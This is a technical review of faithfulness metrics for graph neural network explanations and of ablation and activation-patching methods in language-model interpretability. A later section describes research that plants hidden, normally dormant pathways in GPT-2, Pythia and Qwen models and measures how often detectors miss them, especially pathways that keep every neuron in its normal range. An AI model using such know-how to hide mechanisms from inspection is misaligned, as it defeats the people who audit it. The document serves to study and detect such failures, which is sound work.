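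A high rejection rate proves little by itself, since a metric that rejected everything would get 100% in every column. The complement-swapping metric matches EST on MUTAG, but Azzolin and colleagues found that it also rejects explanations containing all the relevant information, which EST accepted. EST can still reject a good explanation, because it takes the maximum, so one odd output on an unfamiliar graph is enough. This is a severe form of the out-of-distribution problem. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they would rather flag a good explanation than miss a bad one. That makes sense for an auditor looking for a hidden reliance on, say, a protected attribute, but it makes EST a poor tool for ranking explainers whose explanations are all roughly right. EST also can't detect padding, because the whole graph always gets a perfect score of 0.

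The same failure also appeared in an SMGNN trained normally on MNIST-sp. It reached 86.8% accuracy while its explanations highlighted background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of them. On the film reviews, the same architecture highlighted emotional words, and EST rejected 4.3% of its explanations. However, Azzolin and colleagues tuned the models to give small explanations, keeping as little as 1% of the nodes for DIR, and this strong pressure probably makes the failure more common. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* describes a related effect in SMGNNs trained on BA-2Motifs, where the strongest size penalty cut accuracy from above 95% to 81% and made the scores of even the true motif edges unstable.

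The proof doesn't apply directly to post-hoc explainers. GNNExplainer and SubgraphX can't pass the answer to a frozen GNN this way, because the GNN wasn't trained to decode signals from them. This becomes possible when an evaluator retrains the model on the explainer's masks.

Comparing explanations with ground truth wouldn't expose these models either. Azzolin and colleagues also trained models to output explanations very close to the human annotation while relying on attributes that the explanations left out.

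### Judging explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues propose a score that removes nothing from the graph. They reason that the true cause of a property stays the same from one population of molecules to another, whereas accidental correlations change. If an explainer finds the true cause, a new GNN that concentrates on the marked atoms should do better on unfamiliar populations. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) measures the gain:

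$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Both performances are balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over the classes) on a shifted test set. If the ordinary GNN scores 0.70 and the guided one 0.77, EGS is 10%.

They guided a model by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever its output was sensitive to an atom outside the explanation. The model still received whole molecules. They created the shift by sorting each dataset by a property such as molecular weight, cutting it into four equal parts, training on one and testing on the others. They did this for the two synthetic datasets with broken triangles and pentagons, a version of MUTAG with 4,592 molecules, and 1,946 molecules labelled for fluoride and carbonyl groups. With four architectures, five folds, eight explainers, ground-truth guidance and an unguided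 baseline, they trained 11,200 models in total.

In the main results, with a GAT, ground-truth explanations had a positive EGS in all 32 combinations of property and training split, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58. On MUTAG split by weight, their EGS was 10.35, 5.95, 2.73 and 7.22 for the four training parts. Most explainers also had a positive EGS there, but well below that of ground truth, and one gradient-based explainer made the model worse in two of the four cases.

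These gains look larger than they are, because for each training part Zhang and colleagues report only the best result among the three remaining test parts. The best of three noisy gains is usually positive even if guidance does nothing. All 32 reported gains are positive, which is unlikely to happen by luck, so some of the effect is probably real. An average over the test parts would show how much. With a GIN, guidance from the expert annotation lowered performance on the fluoride and carbonyl data in two of the four splits.

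The explainer comparison has another problem. Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's output to its most common connected pattern and mark every match in the dataset. On the triangle data, that pattern was often a plain path of three nodes, which matches nearly everywhere. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty had nothing to apply to and EGS was exactly 0. We can learn little about the explainers from those zeros, because they result from the matching procedure.

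EGS also measures something different from fidelity. The GNN from the first section detects mutagens by their fused rings. A new model that concentrates on rings will generalise badly, so an explainer that faithfully marks them gets a low EGS. An explainer that always marked the nitro group would score higher, even though the original model doesn't use it. The score therefore suits a chemist studying toxicity but is misleading for someone auditing a particular model.

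### What recent papers evaluate

Before proposing AIM, a set of ten metrics, Proszewska and Siddharth listed which properties earlier work tests. Their table covers 19 papers from 2019 to 2025 and marks whether each accounts for the distribution shift that masking causes.

| Property | Papers that test it | Of these, papers that account for distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 16 | 2 |
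| Necessity | 7 | 1 |
| Agreement with ground truth | 11 | not marked |
| Sparsity | 10 | not marked |
| Robustness to small changes | 3 | not marked |
| Consistency across conditions | 2 | not marked |

Only *Zorro* and the robust fidelity paper pass on sufficiency, and only the robust fidelity paper passes on necessity. The selection exaggerates how often papers neglect the distribution shift, since it omits GInX-Eval, OAR and F-Fidelity, which were all designed to deal with it. It better represents papers that introduce explainers. Some marks under sufficiency may also belong under necessity, because Proszewska and Siddharth use "sufficiency" for Fidelity+.

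Seventeen of the 19 compare explainers, and only five compare models. AIM is meant to do both. It covers agreement with ground truth, five properties of single explanations (sufficiency, necessity, robustness to changes in nodes and in edges, and consistency), and three properties of the general patterns a model has learned. It leaves out sparsity on the grounds that rewarding small explanations may encourage explainers to omit features that matter. That is a reasonable objection to using sparsity as a score, but evaluators still need to control explanation size because several necessity scores are unaffected by padding.

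### Five checks to run on any metric

The simplest check is to compare the explanations with random ones of the same size. Some of the random explanations should be connected, because scattered deletions can do more damage than connected ones. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) shows why every results table should include this comparison, since testing against an uninformed baseline made it hard to claim that the built-in explanations were faithful at all.

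The next control is reversed ground truth, the size-matched version of Amara and colleagues' Inverse control. It should score below the true explanation. This test only works if the model uses the motif, so the evaluator should first break the motif in some test graphs, repair it in others, and confirm that the predictions change accordingly.

A constant explanation tests whether the metric gives high scores to explanations that ignore the individual graph. One version marks the whole graph every time. Another marks one fixed kind of bond for each predicted class, like the green and violet nodes. If either scores higher than a good explanation, the metric is favoring size or encoding of the label. For a self-explainable model, it helps to train a version with planted explanations, as Azzolin and colleagues did, and count how many the metric rates as faithful.

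Explanation sizes should match in all of these comparisons, and also across datasets. In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, explanations had about 60% lower unfaithfulness when the planted motif was a triangle than when it was the larger house. An evaluator can test directly whether a metric penalises padding by adding irrelevant edges to an explanation. In node classification with a two-layer GNN that passes messages only between neighbours, edges far enough from the target node can't affect its prediction. If adding ten of these edges doesn't change the score, the metric can't be used to compare explanations of different sizes.

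Finally, the evaluator should repeat the evaluation on models trained from several random seeds. In the normally trained models on the coloured-node data, Fidelity− rejected an average of 54% of SMGNN's explanations, with a standard deviation of 45 points across seeds, so a single seed could have suggested that nearly all of them were good or that nearly all were bad. Di Mauro and colleagues use a sound procedure in which they average the scores of all graphs within one model, then average the models of different depths that share a seed, and treat the ten seeds as the only independent observations.

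The number of seeds limits what a test can establish. Di Mauro and colleagues use a sign-flip test, which compares the observed average difference with the averages from every possible combination of signs for the per-seed differences. Ten seeds give 1,024 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/1024, or about 0.002. Both papers by Azzolin and colleagues use five seeds, which give 32 combinations and a smallest p-value of about 0.06. Even if one explainer beat another on all five seeds, this test couldn't reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

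## The same problem when parts of language models are ablated

Interpretability researchers ablate parts of a language model much as a GNN evaluator deletes bonds from a molecular graph. When the model's behaviour changes, they have to decide whether it changed because they removed an important part or because the ablation put the model in a state that never arose in training.

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs process each position separately. An activation is the value that a component computes for a particular input.

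A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, thought to carry out a task. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced a circuit for this task by hand.

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives, which corresponds to Fidelity−. They test whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself and checking whether the behaviour fails, which corresponds to Fidelity+. Since a circuit is a small part of the model, the sufficiency test disturbs far more of the model than the necessity test does, just as Fidelity− disturbs more of the graph than Fidelity+ when explanations are small.

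Researchers can also run the sufficiency test in reverse by giving the model a corrupted prompt, with different names, and copying in the circuit's activations from the original prompt. If the circuit is sufficient, the model should give the original answer. As Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, this test is looser because the restored information can travel on through connections outside the circuit. The equivalent for molecules would be to add a nitro group to a safe compound and check whether the model now classifies it as mutagenic.

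### What to put in a component's place

A researcher who ablates an attention head has to choose a vector to replace its output, because later layers still need an input there.

| Ablation | Replacement | What stays close to normal | Closest method for graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | a vector of zeros | nothing in particular | zeroed atom features, message suppression |
| noise | the original value plus random noise | little, if the noise is strong | none |
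| mean | the component's average over many prompts | information common to all the prompts | none |
| resample | its activation on another random prompt | the value itself, but not its combination with the rest | RDT-Fidelity |
| counterfactual | its activation on a matched prompt | nearly everything except the detail under study | chemically valid replacements |
| optimal | the constant that disturbs the output least | the output, as far as a constant allows | none |

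Replacing a component's output with zero is arbitrary, since the component may never output anything near zero. The mean output is less arbitrary but can also be a value that never occurs. If a head outputs 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, its mean over a balanced set of prompts is 0.

Resampling avoids this by using a real activation. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, builds on resampling. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should make no difference if a proposed explanation is right. The full method treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that this is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

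Counterfactual ablation changes as little as possible. For the store prompt, the matched prompt is the same sentence with other names. The replacement activation still contains the grammar and the position of each word, and only the names differ.

### Circuit scores before 2025

Miller and colleagues showed how strongly a circuit's score depends on these choices. They examined seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Then they rescored the GPT-2 circuit. The score is the circuit's logit difference (the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name in the prompt) as a percentage of the full model's.

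Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87% using mean ablation of whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, so the circuit alone gave the correct name a bigger lead than the full model did. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of connections. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit.

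The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the differences first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Scores on some individual prompts reached tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide a circuit that reproduces the model badly on many inputs.

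Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They used tiny transformers that the program Tracr compiles from code, so the algorithm is known. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection in this model supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy.

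In an earlier comparison, three search algorithms that relied on resampling had failed to fully recover the zero-ablation circuit, which was used as the ground truth. When the resampling circuit was used instead, all three recovered it perfectly. Di Mauro and colleagues later found a similar effect for GNNs.

### Optimal ablation

If every replacement gives a different score, one response is to look for the replacement that does the least harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can hurt a model. Deletion removes the component's information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the model in an incoherent state that training never covered. In the nitrobenzene calculation, deletion corresponds to the lost information and spoofing to the model's error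 on the fragment.

Their method replaces the component's value with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $M(X)$ is the model's output on prompt $X$, $M_A(X,a)$ is its output when component $A$ has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Gradient descent finds the constant, usually starting from the mean.

The constant deletes all the information the component carried about the particular prompt, and so does any replacement chosen independently of the prompt. A random replacement can't do better on average than the best constant, because an average of losses is never below the smallest one. Any damage such a replacement does beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore spoofing.

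By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss that common ablation methods cause. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the two-names task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Li and Janson also ranked the components by importance under each method. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.59 for zero ablation.

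They then searched for circuits. With 1,000 connections kept and the rest ablated optimally, the best circuit's loss was 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Hand-traced circuits also did much better under optimal ablation. On the two-names task, the search improved on the hand-traced circuit's loss by only 29% at equal size under optimal ablation, while under the other methods it found smaller circuits with a loss 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the hand-traced circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model. The argument is partly circular, like the one for KAFT.

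Another reason for caution is that the constant is chosen only to give a low loss, so it need not be a value that the component ever takes. It could lower the loss by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. Li and Janson did not test for this, but later work on other optimised interventions makes it a serious possibility.

### How far patched activations leave the natural distribution

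Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) measured the departure directly in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They start with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher patches one coordinate, combining the first number from the point (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the coordinates avoids this. RDT-Fidelity has the same problem when it draws an atom's features independently of one another.

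They then tested three techniques on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of activation to move an input from one class to the other.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, and the researcher puts the rewritten version back into the model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of the activations to find directions that behave like a variable, so that swapping the value along them between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

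For each technique, they computed the Wasserstein distance between the patched and natural activations and compared it with a baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. The distance from patched to natural activations exceeded the baseline every time, even when the patch changed the model's behaviour exactly as intended.

Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For example, if later layers multiply the activation by a matrix $W$ and the patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the output can't change. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

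Their worked example has three hidden units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network outputs "class A" if the units' sum is above 0. Two natural inputs belong to class A and two to class B, and the researcher adds the mean difference to the class B inputs.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
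| B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network classifies both patched inputs as class A, which appears to confirm that the mean difference encodes the class, but in case 1 this result comes entirely from unit 3, which no natural input activates. In case 2 it comes from unit 1, as it does for a natural member of class A, although Grant and colleagues describe the whole patch as crossing the boundary through a hidden pathway.

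As a safeguard, they suggest moving the patched vector to the nearest mixture of natural class A vectors. This switches off unit 3, and the input is no longer class A, but it also undoes case 2, which used a natural unit. Both patched vectors move to the midpoint of the two class A vectors, where the sum is 0. So the average of two members of class A isn't itself in class A in this network, and mean ablation can go wrong in the same way.

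A patch can also do damage that the test doesn't reveal. In an extension of the example, the network also takes a context value. It assigns the patched case 1 to class A when that value is below 0.75 and to a third class when it is above, although a value of 0.8 never produces the third class on a natural input. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would conclude that the patch is safe.

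To reduce the divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS training loss that pulls each patched vector $\hat h$ towards $h_{CL}$, the average of natural vectors with the same values of the variables:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this kind of loss alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and more than 99% of patches still had the intended effect. The learned directions also transferred better to classes outside the training set. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the loss with a small weight reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say they have no general method for telling the two apart.

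### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described how patching along a single direction can produce an "interpretability illusion" through hidden pathways. For example, a network might have three internal units. Units 1 and 3 both copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0 on natural inputs. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

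| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| input 1, patched along the sum of units 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patch switched on the dormant unit 2 using a signal from unit 1, which does not affect the output. Because the last two rows have the same output, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores its answer in units 1 and 2.

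Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. Here that leaves only unit 2, which is 0 for both inputs, so the second patch has no effect, which reveals the illusion. If the second patch worked about as well as the first, that would be evidence against an illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Nobody disputes that the three-unit network behaves as described, but it was still unknown how often a trained model contains something like unit 2 that a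 search would find, or which successful patches in a real model had worked for the wrong reason.

### Planting the wrong mechanism

Liu and Chen (2026) supplied the missing ground truth in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to trained models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit has a threshold above the highest input it receives on any benchmark prompt, so it never fires on those prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes the model into an unusual state can make the unit fire.

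In one of the benchmark's two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The prompts come in pairs, and an intervention succeeds if it switches the model's answer on one prompt to the answer for the other. Liu and Chen then turn the planted units off and repeat the intervention. If the answer returns to the original, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

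Most of the planted pathways are visible in single units, either as new units that fire or as existing neurons pushed beyond their normal range. The hardest kind to detect spreads its signal over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its normal range, so only the combination is unusual.

They scored several detectors over 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. The simplest detector measures the distance from the patched activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Their own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), uses the layers after the patch. It records the range of each MLP neuron in natural runs that give the same answer, then repeats the patched run with every neuron held inside that range. HPC is the resulting drop in the answer's logit lead, divided by a typical natural lead. For example, if a patch gives a lead of 3, holding the neurons in range cuts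 it to 0.5, and a typical natural lead is 4, then HPC is 2.5/4 ≈ 0.63.

The table shows results for only the successful interventions on the pronoun task. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Planted pathway | Distance to nearest neighbour | HPC | HPC with projection |
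|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | one neuron pushed out of range | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small | all neurons in range | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | one neuron pushed out of range | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | all neurons in range | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | one neuron pushed out of range | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-6.9B | all neurons in range | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
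| Qwen2.5-7B | one neuron pushed out of range | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | all neurons in range | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance did worse than guessing in every row, so the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. This is a problem for any correction that treats distance from the data as a measure of error. For example, *reward-lens*, Nadaf's 2026 software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags a patch as pernicious if it is far from natural activations and has a large effect. OAR's weights rest on a related assumption about graphs.

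HPC does much better when the pathway shows up in single neurons, but this is partly by construction, since holding neurons in range nearly switches such pathways off. The in-range rows are the fairer test. In those rows, projecting the later layers' activations onto nearby natural ones before clamping helps on the Pythia models, but nothing Liu and Chen tried works reliably on Qwen2.5-7B. Their scores are also somewhat unstable. Rerunning one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card changed some AUROCs by up to 0.21.

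The results on DAS are relevant to the earlier dispute. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task with visible pathways present, the planted units supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100% of its successes. Gradient descent found the shortcut more easily than the model's own mechanism. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%, but slightly lowered the success rate. When they barred DAS from the directions that contain the genuine signal, 92 to 100% of the remaining successes still ran mainly through planted pathways, even with the penalty.

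In the unmodified models, though, HPC flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions as depending heavily on out-of-range neurons. DAS on Pythia-6.9B succeeded 2,232 times even with its strongest direction barred, and HPC flagged none of those successes. That fits the view in Wu and colleagues' reply that real models store a genuine signal in more directions than a narrow search would suggest. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, with 49 suspicious cases among 154 successes of restricted DAS on the is/are task. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody planted anything in the model.

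The low rates don't rule out hidden pathways in trained models. In a control run on models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range. If trained models contain hidden pathways that keep every neuron in range, the check would have missed nearly all of them.

### Fine-tuning a language model on masked text

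Text classifiers offer a closer parallel to the graph problem, because the evaluator edits the input. To test whether an explanation has found the important words, the evaluator masks those words and measures the loss in accuracy. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) cites GInX-Eval as evidence of the out-of-distribution problem. It fine-tunes RoBERTa so that masked text is in distribution for the model.

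Models like RoBERTa are pretrained to fill in masked words, but usually with only 12 to 15% of the words masked, and fine-tuning on ordinary text can undo what they learned about the mask symbol. Madsen and colleagues therefore left half of each training batch intact and masked words in the other half, at a rate chosen at random between 0 and 100% for each text. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy on unmasked text did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes over the data and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic tasks.

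They checked in two ways whether masked text was out of distribution. With every word masked, a sensible classifier should still do as well as always guessing the most common class. The ordinary fine-tuned model did worse, which clearly indicates distortion, while the masked fine-tuned model passed. They also ran a statistical test that compares the model's internal activations on each masked text with those on a validation set. It consistently found masked text to be in distribution only after masked fine-tuning, though passing such a test doesn't prove that there is no problem. GNN evaluators could use the first check almost unchanged by feeding the model molecules with every bond deleted.

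Madsen and colleagues score an explanation by masking the highest-ranked words, recomputing the explanation on what remains, and repeating until every word is masked. An explanation is faithful if accuracy falls faster than under random masking. They report the area between the two accuracy curves as a percentage of the area for an ideal explanation, which would immediately lower accuracy to the fully masked level.

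On SST2, a set of film reviews, a gradient-based explanation scored 40%, compared with 26% under a version of ROAR that retrains after each step. A method that masks one word at a time and records the effect scored 171%. The score can exceed 100% because this method distinguishes words that support the prediction from words that oppose it. Masking only the supporting words can make the model predict the opposite label, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything does.

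The best method on SST2, which scored 187%, searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most, so it has the same kind of advantage as SubgraphX on Fidelity+. Madsen and colleagues also report that word-masking methods were the most faithful overall, which they expected because their model can handle masks. Some of this result may come from the explainers masking words just as the evaluation does.

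F-Fidelity also fine-tunes on random masks, but only to produce a copy for scoring. Madsen and colleagues intend people to deploy the fine-tuned model, so the model that produces the score is the one in use, and the objection that retraining changes the model no longer applies. But nobody can use their method to audit a model that someone else has already trained. As with F-Fidelity, masking can also make labels wrong. For example, a review containing "not good" keeps its negative label after "not" is masked.

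### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Researchers in both fields have trouble separating the effects of missing information from those of an abnormal state, but differences between the fields affect which remedies work in both.

A graph mask edits the input, so people can inspect the result. For example, a chemist can see that a carbon has too few bonds without knowing anything about the GNN. Ablating part of a language model changes its internal values, and there is no outside standard for which values are valid. Researchers can only compare them with the activations that the model produces on real text. These are easy to collect because text is abundant, whereas a molecular dataset may contain only a few thousand compounds.

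Text also has a mask symbol, which marks where something is missing. A deleted bond leaves no such trace, so the GNN processes a cut molecule as if it were a whole molecule with an odd structure. Someone training a GNN from scratch could add a "masked" type for atoms and bonds and apply it at random during training, as Madsen and colleagues do with words.

Prompts often come in matched pairs. Swapping the names in the store sentence leaves every other token in place, so a researcher can copy activations position by position. Li and Janson point out that even for text, such pairs take ingenuity to construct and may not exist for broader behaviours. Nadaf's reward models don't need constructed pairs, because their training data already consist of better and worse answers to the same question. Molecules rarely match this well. Nitrobenzene and toluene differ in one group, but the nitro group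 has three non-hydrogen atoms and the methyl group has one, so some activations have no counterpart. A dataset is also unlikely to contain a partner for every molecule, so evaluators depend on a generator to produce the missing ones.

Another difference is that a circuit describes how a model does a task in general, whereas most GNN explainers account for one prediction at a time. An attention head exists on every prompt, so its output has a mean over prompts, and Li and Janson can fit a constant to replace it. The bond between the fourth and fifth atoms of one molecule has no counterpart in the next molecule, so it has no such mean or constant.

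Ground truth is stronger for language models, where researchers can use compiled transformers and planted pathways to know what the model computes. In BA-2Motifs, they know only that the planted motif determines the label, not how the GNN predicts it. Researchers could test graph metrics equally well by planting a silent pathway in a trained GNN and checking whether explanations that work through it get high fidelity scores.

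Suppressing a message is already an internal zero ablation, so an evaluator could use the other replacements from the table instead. The node in the earlier example averages three messages, each equal to 3. Suppressing two of them lowers the average to 1, partly because 0 may be a value that messages never take. If the average message across the dataset is 2, replacing the two messages with that value gives (2 + 2 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.3. The average then drops by about 0.7 instead of 2, and the drop reflects how much these two messages differ from typical ones. As in language models, the mean may also be unnatural. An evaluator could check for this by keeping the later layers' units within the range they have on whole molecules with the same prediction.
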